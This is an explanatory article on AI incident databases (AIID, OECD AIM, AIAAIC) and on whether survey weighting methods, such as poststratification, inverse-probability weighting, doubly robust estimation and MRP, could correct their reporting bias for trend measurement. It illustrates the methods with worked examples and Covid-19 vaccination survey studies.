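# Can weighting for reporting bias make AI incident databases usable for measuring trends?

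## What do AI incident databases record, and what could a trend in them mean?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm, such as when a driverless car hits a cyclist or transcription software adds a false note about drug use to a patient's medical file. Since 2018, several groups have built public databases of these events, mostly from news stories. Governments collect little data that could replace them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring AI-specific incident reports. These laws are all narrow, and none requires anyone to publish the reports. So people who want to know whether AI does more harm than it did a few years ago usually have to rely on charts of press coverage.

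Those charts climb steeply. Reading the climb as rising danger assumes that the share of incidents reaching the databases has stayed the same. Pollsters face a related problem when people volunteer for an online poll, because they get too many of some kinds of people and too few of others. They correct for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others. Whether weighting could also work on incident databases depends first on what a count of incidents consists of.

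### Three databases and their routes from event to record

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists three commonly cited databases, each with its own definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database (AIID) began in 2018 as "a humble spreadsheet", its founder, Sean McGregor, writes in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, was an early sponsor, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). The Responsible AI Collaborative, which McGregor directs, now runs the database.

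AIID's editors count as an incident any "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) classifies it as a near harm when a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power, but usually not when the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because a safeguard worked.

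Anyone can submit a source to AIID. An editor then checks whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system was identifiably involved and helped cause it, whether there was harm or a credible near harm, and whether at least one source supports the account. Model errors that occur only in testing normally don't qualify. Neither do chatbot outages, however many users complain, unless someone documents a serious consequence. AIID classifies a danger that has not yet produced an event separately, as an "issue".

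AIID's editors call each source document a report, and they attach all reports about one event to a single incident entry, or record. A lawsuit two years later adds a report and leaves the number of incidents alone. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in their 2026 count, and by September 2026 the front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed entries numbered up to 1,697. (The number is a label, and the true total may be a little lower, since editors retire duplicates.)

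Editors date an incident by when the harm occurred, if they can establish it, and use the publication date only as a last resort. The counts for past years therefore keep growing as older incidents are added. That September page included a knife attack in Zürich in October 2024, which the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT, and a Kansas police lieutenant's use of licence-plate readers to track his estranged wife, which a local station had covered in October 2022. Under the dating rule, neither counts as a 2026 incident.

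Software does the sorting at the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy countries, develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a pipeline in use since November 2024:

- A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same happening. AIM retrieves the clusters tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day.
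- A small language model (GPT-4o mini) filters out clusters that seem irrelevant. A larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories, working from a summary of each cluster.
- The models repeat the exercise on the individual articles, and the cluster takes whichever label most of its articles received.
- The pipeline compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in AIM, and another model decides whether any of them belong together.

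How much remains is a little unclear because the OECD gives two figures for the daily yield, around 10 and an average of 30. The pipeline adds articles to an event for up to four days. The OECD warns that a story appearing later is likely to enter as a separate event, so one incident can become several records.

The OECD defines an incident as an event that causes actual harm, directly or indirectly, to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard, and users can filter hazards out. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM, so even without the hazards, its list was about six times as long as AIID's.

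The last of the three is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), which Charlie Pownall founded in 2019, according to beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*. As with AIID, anyone may submit an entry, and reviewers check it before publication. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted 905 entries in May 2024; *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used 1,478. Including controversies widens the database's scope a good deal. For example, it has an entry about scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions, which Agarwal and Nene do not consider an incident under the OECD's definition.

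These differences affect which events count as incidents, as well as the totals. A near collision that a bystander averts could be an incident at AIID and a hazard at AIM. AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event "that becomes public" and amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Under that definition, a harm nobody hears about is not an incident, so asking how many AIAAIC incidents went unrecorded requires a different definition.

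A single record can also cover more than one victim. AIID's editors may enter a coordinated campaign as one incident. When Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many harmful chatbot conversations lay behind 12 AIID entries, it estimated between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all from two broad entries. Combining the databases doesn't help much either. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* pooled 9,705 entries from the three databases without removing overlaps, so a single event can appear more than once.

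### The published rises and how people read them

The most widely quoted figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical digest from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). According to the report, AIID has 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024. The annual total had stayed under 100 until 2022. AIM's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. Stanford HAI concludes that both databases show "a consistent and sharp increase in reported AI incidents", and notes in a footnote that past years' totals keep changing.

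It is easy to omit the word "reported" when describing a rise in incidents. Jeanmaire and Boger's 2025 policy paper for The Future Society, which Mengesha and colleagues cite, is titled *AI Incidents Are Rising*, followed by a call for the United States to prepare for AI failures. A United Nations University (UNU) summary of the Stanford figures keeps the word "documented", but presents the rise as evidence that trust in AI is not keeping pace with its abilities.

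Other readers have attributed the same numbers to different causes. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* attributes the increase to wider use of AI systems in real-world settings. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny, which would increase the share of incidents that get recorded.

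Demand for firm statements is strong enough that some go beyond the evidence. Abraham and colleagues report that an AIID blog post described deepfake-enabled fraud as "a default business model", and that four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline citing a study for the claim that fraud was taking place "on an industrial scale". In AIID's more cautious advice to researchers, Atherton and McGregor warn against treating incident counts as comparative safety rates without a sound measure of use and an account of coverage bias.

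### What a count is made of

Both Abraham and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues split a raw count into the same three factors. With a term added for entries that should not be there, the relation is:

**records = exposure × harm rate × recording probability + duplicates and false entries**

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, so multiplying the two gives the total number of incidents. The recording probability is the chance that an incident ends up in a given database.

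We can learn little from the total number of records alone. Suppose doctors use an AI tool to transcribe appointments, and it sometimes writes a harmful falsehood into a patient's file. The database holds 100 records of this in year 1 and 200 in year 2. There are three possible reasons for the increase.

| | Appointments | Harms per 10,000 appointments | Harms that happened | Recording probability | Records |
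|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Year 2, wider use | 20 million | 1 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Year 2, worse tool | 10 million | 2 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Year 2, keener press | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

If use has widened, patients as a group suffer twice the harm, although no single appointment has become riskier. If the tool has got worse, a regulator might want to withdraw it. If only press coverage has changed, harm to patients has not. If use quadrupled while the harm rate halved, records would again double, even though the tool would be twice as safe per appointment. Adding 100 duplicate entries would also raise the count from 100 to 200.

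Leaving duplicates and false entries aside, a database's total is the product of AI use, the average harm rate and the probability that a harm is recorded, so changes in these factors also multiply. AIID's total for 2025 was 1.55 times its total for 2024. If AI use doubled over that year and the recording probability did not change, the average harm rate fell by about 22%. If the recording probability also rose by a fifth, the harm rate fell by about 35%. If use grew by only a fifth and the recording probability did not change, the harm rate rose by about 29%. These changes in use and recording are guesses, and the published totals are consistent with all of them.

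Mengesha and colleagues examine a real case in which the parts of the formula seem to change in different directions. They asked how often chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when users in the United States seek support. Matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025 in AIID, and from eight to 77 in AIM. After removing duplicates and general stories about the problem, the researchers had only one individual case from AIM for 2024 and three for 2025, so the last term of the formula far outweighed the others for these AIM entries.

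The researchers estimated the harm itself without using the databases. They estimated the number of US chatbot users and applied OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then multiplied by the share of replies that fell short of OpenAI's standard, which they put at roughly 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of that year. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations out of 4 million relevant ones in 2024, and 4 million out of 12 million in 2025. Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by about 3, so the harm rate fell to a little over half its 2024 level.

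This estimate relies heavily on one company's figures. It holds the 0.15% fixed, so exposure grows only as the number of users grows. The units also differ, because AIID's editors would not normally enter a bad reply that led to nothing further. Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59% probability that use is growing while each conversation becomes safer. They give 10% to both getting worse, and the rest to no clear classification. Still, a sixfold rise in AIID records is compatible with a falling harm rate, which someone looking only at the chart would be unlikely to guess.

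### Four trends a reader might want

People who ask whether AI incidents are rising may mean any of four trends. One is the trend in recorded incidents, the only one the databases supply directly. It shows how much documented harm has come to public notice, and it needs no correction beyond a note of the download date.

The trend in all incidents, recorded or not, matters to those who deal with the damage, such as hospitals, insurers and fraud investigators. The total number of incidents equals exposure times harm rate, and estimating it from recorded incidents requires knowing the probability that an incident is recorded. In the transcription example, the total doubles when the tool is used more widely or gets worse, and stays flat when the press only becomes keener to report incidents.

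By "safer" or "more dangerous", most people mean fewer or more incidents per unit of use. McGregor asks whether the technology is getting more or less safe on a "miles traveled basis". Answering that requires both the probability that an incident is recorded and a measure of exposure. Miles are an obvious unit for driverless cars, but for a general-purpose chatbot an analyst has to choose between users, conversations and tasks. That choice can change the answer if people start using the chatbot more intensively.

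Finally, a trend could be a change in the mix of incident types, which matters to anyone deciding which harms deserve attention first. Booth writes that AIID's reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while its reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. Booth also writes that since 2023, recorded incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

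Such shares are accurate only if every type of incident is equally likely to be recorded, which seems unlikely. Suppose an algorithm wrongly refused benefits 1,000 times in a year that also had 1,000 robotaxi crashes. If the database recorded 20% of the crashes and 2% of the refusals, it would hold 200 crashes and 20 refusals. Crashes would make up 91% of the records but only half of the events.

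A shift in the mix of incidents can also raise the total number of records. Suppose the following year brings 1,500 crashes and 500 refusals, with the same recording probabilities. There are still 2,000 incidents, but the database records 310 of them instead of 220, a rise of 41%. AIID's mix has changed so much that this kind of shift may well account for part of the published increase, but nobody can say how much without knowing the recording probability for each type.

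### Population, sample and weight

In statistics, the population is the full set of things being studied, and the sample is the part that has been observed. For an incident database, the population is every incident that fits the definition in a given period, and the sample is the incidents that have a genuine record.

A unit's inclusion probability is its chance of entering the sample, and in a designed survey the statistician chooses it. Suppose a district has 9,000 homes in town and 1,000 on farms. To estimate how many lack broadband, a surveyor draws 90 town homes and 100 farm homes at random. Each town home has a 1 in 100 chance of selection, and each farm home has a 1 in 10 chance. The weight is one divided by the inclusion probability, so each town home in the sample stands for 100 homes and each farm home for 10. If 9 of the sampled town homes and 50 of the sampled farm homes lack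 broadband, the estimated total is 9 × 100 + 50 × 10 = 1,400 homes, or 14% of the district. Without weights, the surveyor would report 59 homes out of 190, or 31%.

For incidents, the recording probability replaces the inclusion probability. If 10% of transcription harms are recorded in year 1, each record has a weight of ten, and 100 records represent 1,000 harms. If the press then starts covering more of these harms and the probability rises to 20%, the weight drops to five, and 200 records again represent 1,000 harms. An analyst who kept using a weight of ten would estimate 2,000 harms and wrongly conclude that harms had doubled.

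Weighting could in principle remove the effect of changes in recording, if the probability that an incident was recorded is known for each year and each type of incident. It does not correct for duplicates or false entries, which an editor has to remove first. Even a perfectly weighted count cannot show harm per use without a separate measure of use.

A surveyor who draws a random sample knows each member's probability of selection. AIID, AIM and AIAAIC are non-probability samples, which means that incidents enter them by an unknown process. Anyone who wants to weight those incidents has to estimate their probabilities of inclusion from other information.

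## How do statisticians correct a self-selected sample, and how well does it work?

Many pollsters already have to estimate unknown inclusion probabilities because they rely on opt-in panels, pools of people who volunteered to answer surveys, usually online. The standard method is to compare the volunteers with the population on characteristics known for both, such as age and education, to work out which groups are underrepresented.

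Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a town's 10,000 adults use a chatbot. An online poll gets 500 answers.

| | Adults in the town | Poll respondents | Respondents who use a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a degree | 4,000 | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| Without a degree | 6,000 | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 260 (52%) |

The raw figure of 52% is suspect because graduates are 80% of the respondents and only 40% of the town.

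### Weighting to known totals

Calibration means choosing weights that make the sample reproduce totals known from a census or register. Write xᵢ for the measured characteristics of respondent i, wᵢ for the weight, and yᵢ for the answer (1 for a chatbot user, 0 for anyone else). Then:

**Σ wᵢxᵢ = the known population total of x**

**corrected mean = Σ wᵢyᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ**

Each graduate in the poll gets a weight of 4,000 ÷ 400 = 10, and each non-graduate gets 6,000 ÷ 100 = 60. The estimated number of users is 240 × 10 + 20 × 60 = 3,600 out of 10,000, so the corrected mean is 36%.

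This simple version, with separate groups of known size, is called poststratification. Using more characteristics makes it harder, because a pollster may know how many women and how many graduates live in a town but not how many female graduates. Raking avoids this problem by adjusting the weights to match the gender totals, then the education totals, then gender again, until both fit. Yang, Kim and Song (2019), in *Doubly Robust Inference when Combining Probability and Non-probability Samples with High-dimensional Data*, note that this kind of calibration also assumes that either the outcome or the inverse of the inclusion probability is a weighted sum of the characteristics. If young graduates use chatbots far more than their youth and their degrees would separately predict, matching the two totals can leave a bias.

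### Estimating each person's chance of taking part

If a census does not cover the characteristics that matter, researchers can use a reference sample, which is a trustworthy sample of the same population that records those characteristics but not the answer they are after. Suppose a government survey draws 200 of the town's adults at random, so that each stands for 50, and finds 80 with a degree and 120 without. That implies 4,000 graduates and 6,000 others in the town. The estimated chance of answering the poll is then 400 in 4,000 for a graduate and 100 in 6,000 for anyone else. Inverse-probability weighting divides each answer by this chance, which gives weights of 10 and 60 and again a mean of 36%.

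With many characteristics, the analyst usually needs a logistic regression, a model that converts characteristics into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting one would normally require data on everybody in the town, including those who ignored the poll. Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, replace the part of the calculation that covers everybody with an estimate from the reference sample. Write πᵢ for the probability of taking part, dᵢ for the reference sample's own weights (50 in the town), Σₚ for a sum over the poll and Σᵣ for a sum over the reference sample. Their method picks the model that maximises

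**Σₚ log[πᵢ ÷ (1 − πᵢ)] + Σᵣ dᵢ log(1 − πᵢ)**

and then computes

**corrected mean = Σₚ (yᵢ ÷ πᵢ) ÷ Σₚ (1 ÷ πᵢ)**

Combining the two samples and modeling which people came from the poll gives a biased estimate if the calculation ignores how many people each reference member represents. In the town, 400 of the 480 graduates in the combined sample came from the poll, as did 100 of the 220 others. Weighting by the inverses of those fractions gives a mean of 47%, because it ignores that each reference member represents 50 people. Earlier researchers had used versions of this shortcut, and Chen and colleagues found in simulations that it left a bias of 14% to 17% even when the model contained all the right variables.

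### Predicting the answers of people who did not take part

Outcome modelling leaves the chance of taking part alone and predicts the answers instead. The analyst uses the poll to fit a model m(x) of how the answer depends on the characteristics, then applies it to the reference sample:

**corrected mean = Σᵣ dᵢ m(xᵢ) ÷ Σᵣ dᵢ**

In the town, the model predicts 60% for graduates and 20% for others, so the result is (80 × 50 × 0.6 + 120 × 50 × 0.2) ÷ 10,000, which is again 36%. Sample matching is a related but cruder method that gives each member of the reference sample the answer of the most similar person in the poll.

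Multilevel regression with poststratification, which pollsters call MRP, is a popular form of outcome modelling for populations split into many small groups. Dividing a country by region, age, education and ethnicity can easily produce thousands of cells, many with one or two respondents or none. A multilevel model pulls the estimate for a thin cell towards the estimates for similar cells, and pulls harder the fewer respondents the cell has. If the only two older graduates polled in some small region both use chatbots, the model won't conclude that all older graduates there do. The poststratification step then averages the cell estimates according to how many people live in each cell:

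**corrected mean = Σ Nⱼ × (estimate for cell j) ÷ Σ Nⱼ**

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) makes good use of sparse data, but it can only adjust a cell's estimate using answers from other respondents. If respondents differ from nonrespondents within every cell, MRP reproduces the difference.

### Combining the two models

Weighting fails if the model of taking part is wrong, and prediction fails if the model of the answers is wrong. The doubly robust estimator of Chen and colleagues uses both and needs only one of them to be right. It starts from the predicted mean and adds the weighted average of the prediction errors that the analyst can observe in the poll:

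**corrected mean = Σᵣ dᵢ m(xᵢ) ÷ Σᵣ dᵢ + Σₚ wᵢ [yᵢ − m(xᵢ)] ÷ Σₚ wᵢ**, where wᵢ = 1 ÷ πᵢ

Suppose the weights of 10 and 60 are right, but the analyst's prediction model leaves out education and predicts 52% for everyone. More of the 400 graduates use chatbots than the model predicts, so their prediction errors add up to +32, while those of the 100 others add up to −32. The weighted errors sum to 32 × 10 − 32 × 60 = −1,600. Dividing by 10,000 gives a correction of −16 points, which lowers the estimate from 52% to 36%. If instead the weights are wrongly equal but the predictions of 60% and 20% are right, the errors cancel within each group, the correction is zero, and the estimate is still 36%. If both are wrong, with equal weights and a prediction of 52% for everyone, the estimate stays at 52%.

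Chen and colleagues tested inverse-probability weighting, prediction and a doubly robust estimator, which combines the two, on simulated populations of 20,000. They used a self-selected sample of 500 and a reference sample of 1,000, and repeated the simulation 10,000 times. The raw mean was about 28% too high. Weighting was still about 25% too high when the participation model omitted an important variable, and prediction did equally badly when the outcome model omitted it. The doubly robust estimator stayed within 0.2% of the true value in both cases, but they did not report a case in which both models were wrong. The simulation also assumed that volunteering depended only on variables the researchers had recorded, which may not be true of real volunteers.

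Real polling data show how much the estimates depend on those variables. The same paper reanalyses nine opt-in samples that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, bought from eight vendors in 2015. Of the 9,301 respondents, about 42% had at least a bachelor's degree, against 31% in the Current Population Survey, a large government survey. About 9% were Hispanic, against 16%. After adjustment for a common set of demographic variables, the weighting, prediction and doubly robust estimates were very close, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of a reasonable fit. But when they also adjusted for volunteering, which the government survey had measured, the estimated shares of people taking part in school groups and service organisations fell markedly, apparently because people who volunteer for surveys are also more likely to volunteer for other things. All three methods had lacked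 this variable, so their earlier agreement had not shown that the estimates were right.

In Pew's own 2018 comparison of weighting methods, Andrew Mercer, Arnold Lau and Courtney Kennedy similarly concluded that the choice of variables mattered more than the choice of method, and that even the best adjustments left most of the bias in place.

### What has to be true

The methods above all gave 36% for the town because they make the same assumptions. Rafei, Elliott and Flannagan (2022) state these assumptions in *Robust and Efficient Bayesian Inference for Non-Probability Samples*, which estimates crashes per mile driven using data from volunteers whose cars carried sensors.

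Ignorable selection is the most demanding assumption. It means that among people with the same measured characteristics, the chance of taking part does not depend on the answer. In symbols, with R = 1 for people who take part, P(R = 1 | x, y) = P(R = 1 | x). In the town, graduates who use chatbots would have to be no more likely to answer an online poll than graduates who don't, which seems doubtful. Suppose users are twice as likely to respond as non-users with the same education. Then the 60% share of users among responding graduates corresponds to 43% among all graduates, and the 20% share among other respondents corresponds to 11% among all non-graduates. The true share in the town is 24%, but every method above still gives 36%. Analysts cannot detect this error from the data, because neither sample contains the answers of people who stayed away. As Yang, Kim and Song put it, the assumption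 "is not verifiable from the observed data". Analysts can only make it more plausible, by measuring many characteristics that might influence both taking part and the answer.

Positivity means that everyone in the population has some chance of being included (πᵢ > 0 for all i). Suppose 1,000 of the town's 6,000 non-graduates have no internet connection and never use chatbots. The weights let the other non-graduates represent them, so the estimate stays at 36% when the truth is 34%. Weighting can't correct this error because none of those 1,000 people are in the poll. Chen and colleagues say that correcting for such a gap requires an additional source of information about the people left out. Weighting also works poorly when some kinds of people have a tiny chance of taking part, because the one or two who do get enormous weights and their answers can change the estimate a lot.

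The methods also assume that people enter the sample independently of one another, given their characteristics. This fails if someone forwards the poll to a group of like-minded friends. The estimate may still be right on average, but the reported margin of error will be too narrow unless the analyst knows who belongs to which group and adjusts for it. If the 500 respondents came in groups of ten, and the correlation between answers within a group were 0.2, the poll would carry about as much information as 179 independent answers (500 ÷ [1 + 9 × 0.2]).

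Finally, the reference sample has to represent the same population, measure the characteristics in the same way, and select its members separately from the poll. If the government survey had covered only the town centre, where 60% of adults have degrees, the weights would have been 15 and 40, and the estimate would have been 44%. Differences in measurement can be just as harmful. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) examined a Facebook health survey in India whose weights were supposed to correct for age and gender. Men made up 84% of respondents before weighting and 66% after, but only 52% of Indian adults. They suggest the likely reason is that Facebook took gender from users' profiles, and many Indians share accounts or misstate their gender on them.

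### Administrative records

Records that an agency keeps for its own purposes, such as tax files or benefit claims, are also non-probability samples, but their errors come from rules and from who has contact with the agency, rather than from who chooses to take part, as in an opt-in panel. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives the example of US unemployment-insurance wage records, which cover more than 90% of the workforce because the law requires employers to file them, but leave out all federal employers.

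The inclusion probability is close to one for a worker the rules cover and zero for a federal employee. Positivity therefore fails for a known group, which is easier to deal with than an unknown inclination to participate. But coverage can change abruptly when the rules change. The statistician David Hand has warned that administrative data reflect how an agency operates, so a change of policy or definition can look like a change in the world.

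Contact with an agency can also depend on the thing being studied. *Robust Model-based Inference for Non-Probability Samples* (Rafei, Elliott and Flannagan, 2022) uses detailed records of crash injuries from a network of US trauma centres. The centres tend to be in cities and to recruit badly hurt patients, so a raw average would overstate how dangerous crashes are. The reference sample is a government probability survey of crashes, which works because it shares many variables with the trauma centre records and also covers crashes with milder injuries.

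When analysts can link individual records, they can do better than weighting. Jae-Kwang Kim and Siu-Ming Tam proposed treating the administrative file as a completely counted part of the population and using a survey only for the rest:

**total = (total in the file) + (number of people outside the file) × (survey average among people outside the file)**

Suppose an agency's file covers 9,000 of a region's 10,000 workers and shows that 900 of them have a second job. A random survey of 200 workers includes 20 whom the agency cannot find in its file, and 8 of those 20 have a second job. The estimated total is 900 + 1,000 × 0.4 = 1,300, or 13% of workers, compared with 10% from the file alone. This method works even if people outside the file differ from those inside it, but it requires a survey that reaches both groups and accurate linkage, since a worker whose name the agency misspelled would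 count as missing from the file. In this example, the 40% rate for workers outside the file is also based on only 20 people.

### How a small bias spoils a large sample

It would be useful to know how much damage a given amount of self-selection does. Meng derived an exact answer for the error of a sample average. Take a population of N people. Let Y be each person's answer, and let R be 1 if that person's answer is in the data and 0 if it isn't. Write E for an average over the whole population. The share of the population in the data is f = E(R), and the sample average is E(RY) ÷ E(R), because R removes everyone whose answer is missing. The error is the sample average minus the true average:

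**error = E(RY) ÷ E(R) − E(Y) = [E(RY) − E(R) E(Y)] ÷ f**

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and Y. A covariance equals the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of Y is σ, and that of R, which can only be 0 or 1, is √[f(1 − f)]. Substituting these and cancelling gives:

**error = ρ × √[(1 − f) ÷ f] × σ**

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation, which measures how strongly being in the data is correlated with giving a particular answer. The middle term shrinks as the data cover more of the population and reaches zero when they cover everyone. The spread σ matters because if everyone in the population gives the same answer, even a badly chosen sample gives the right result.

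In the town, if the true figure is 36%, the raw poll is 16 points too high. The poll covers 5% of adults, so the middle term is √19, or about 4.36, and σ is 0.48. The correlation is therefore 0.16 ÷ (4.36 × 0.48), or about 0.08. Even a correlation this small makes the 500 answers about as accurate as a random sample of nine.

The loss is greater in a large population. In a random sample, ρ is around 1 ÷ √N, which is small enough in a big country to offset a small f. With self-selection, ρ need not shrink as the population grows. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump in 2016 and saying so in a large election survey. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. A pollster who computed the usual margin of error from 2.3 million answers would therefore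 be far too confident in a wrong estimate.

The identity also holds for weighted averages if we multiply R by the weight and replace the sample size n with n ÷ (1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the town, weights of 10 and 60 have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 20, so the 500 answers count as 250. That loss is worth accepting if weighting brings the correlation close to zero, but not if the weights vary a lot without removing much bias.

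None of this provides a correction by itself, because calculating ρ requires knowing the true average, which the poll is meant to estimate. The identity also assumes that people answer truthfully.

### A test against official vaccination records

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three US surveys of Covid-19 vaccination with the count of first doses that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiles from state and local records. Surveys can rarely be checked against a figure this close to the truth.

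| | Facebook survey | Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Carnegie Mellon University with Facebook | US Census Bureau | Axios and the polling firm Ipsos |
| Recruitment | Invitations in Facebook's news feed | Texts and emails to sampled households | Panel recruited by post from random addresses |
| Responses | About 250,000 a week | About 75,000 per wave | About 1,000 per wave |
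| Education and race in the weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overestimate by mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4 points |

Both large surveys invited people at random rather than using an opt-in panel, but most people ignore such invitations, so the respondents largely selected themselves. The Axios-Ipsos confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The large surveys' intervals almost never did, because their huge samples produced very narrow intervals around the wrong number. In April 2021 the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

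Poor weighting explains some of this. Even after weighting, adults with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of the Facebook sample in March 2021, compared with 39% of the population, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. But Household Pulse did weight on education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high in May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, much as the Facebook survey did. That estimate was about 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey in the same period. Most of Axios-Ipsos's advantage must have come from whom it recruited. Ipsos gives tablets and internet access to panel members who have none, for instance, though they made up only about 1% of respondents. The researchers suspect that political allegiance and rural residence, which neither large survey weighted on, account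 for some of the remaining bias.

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped design the Facebook survey, suggest that question wording may also have affected the results. Both large surveys asked people directly whether they had had a vaccine, while Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have" as one of the answers. People may find it easier to admit to being unvaccinated if they can say that a relative has been vaccinated. Nobody tested the two wordings side by side, so the size of this effect is unknown. Weighting could not remove the effect of wording on people's answers, because it adjusts only the mix of people.

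### Did the error stay constant?

A biased survey could still measure change if its bias stayed the same from month to month. The Facebook survey's documentation recommended using it this way, on the grounds that errors are likely to be stable over short periods. But both large surveys overestimated vaccination by only a few points in January 2021, and their errors grew to 14 and 17 points in about four months. They therefore overstated how fast vaccination was rising as well as how many people were vaccinated.

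The survey's error can grow even if people's willingness to respond stays the same. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge this, and Reinhart and Tibshirani built a simple model to show why. In their model, half the population is keen on vaccines and half is sceptical. Keen people are four times as likely to answer the survey and, at any given time, twice as likely to be vaccinated. Because these ratios stay constant, keen people always make up 80% of respondents, and the survey's estimate is always 1.2 times the true figure. When 15% of the population is vaccinated, the survey shows 18%, an error of 3 points. When 60% is vaccinated, it shows 72%, an error of 12 points.

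In the real data, Reinhart and Tibshirani found roughly this straight-line relationship for the first several months, with a different slope in each state. The slopes flattened in April and May. Reluctant people may have become more willing both to get vaccinated and to answer surveys, or the change may have occurred because the CDC figures began to include children aged 12 and over, while the survey covered only adults.

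They also argue that Bradley and colleagues judged the survey by the wrong standard, since its purpose was to detect trends and local outbreaks. On 27 March 2021, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the Facebook survey did. They report a close match over time too, with a rank correlation above 0.8 between the survey's series and the official one in most states. This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the share of people who have had a first dose can hardly fall, so two series could agree on the order of the weeks and still disagree badly about how fast the share rose.

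Yang and colleagues found that between February and May 2021, the Facebook survey's median error in the US was about 13 points for the level of vaccination and 0.7 points for the change from one week to the next. In India, the errors were 39 points and 0.3 points. The survey was much better at measuring changes than levels, but the weekly changes were small and the errors added up. Over the US period, the official rate rose from about 16% to 62%, while the survey's estimate rose from 21% to 77%, overstating the rise by about 21%.

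An error can also change direction over time. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, a study of Covid-19 vaccination rates in Germany, compared 34 surveys with official benchmarks for people aged 18 to 59. The errors ranged from 10.7 points too low to 17.8 points too high. Seven of the eight surveys that began between February and June 2021 underestimated the rate, and their median error was 2.6 points. Surveys that began in July or later were less accurate, and nearly all overestimated it. The surveys had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate a change in who responds. Still, a trend line drawn through the early and late results would have shown a much steeper rise than the one that took place.

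### When selection depends on the answer

Much of the methodological work in this field still assumes ignorable selection. For example, *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) develops better confidence intervals for yes-or-no questions. The intervals stay between 0% and 100%, and they performed well in simulations. In large samples, however, the estimates at the centre of the intervals are equivalent to those of existing methods, so any bias from non-ignorable selection would remain.

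Without the assumption, the town poll can only place the share of adults who use a chatbot within a very wide range. The poll found 260 users, and 9,500 adults did not take part. If none of those 9,500 uses a chatbot, the true share is 2.6%, and if all of them do, it is 97.6%. Narrowing that range requires either new information about the people who did not take part or an explicit guess about them.

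Selection models, which the economist James Heckman pioneered, jointly describe whether people take part and how they answer, and allow the unmeasured causes of the two to be correlated. They work best with a variable that affects whether people take part but has no effect on their answers. Without one, the result depends heavily on the mathematical form the analyst chooses. Michael Bailey, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argues that pollsters should create such a variable by randomising how hard they try to get a response.

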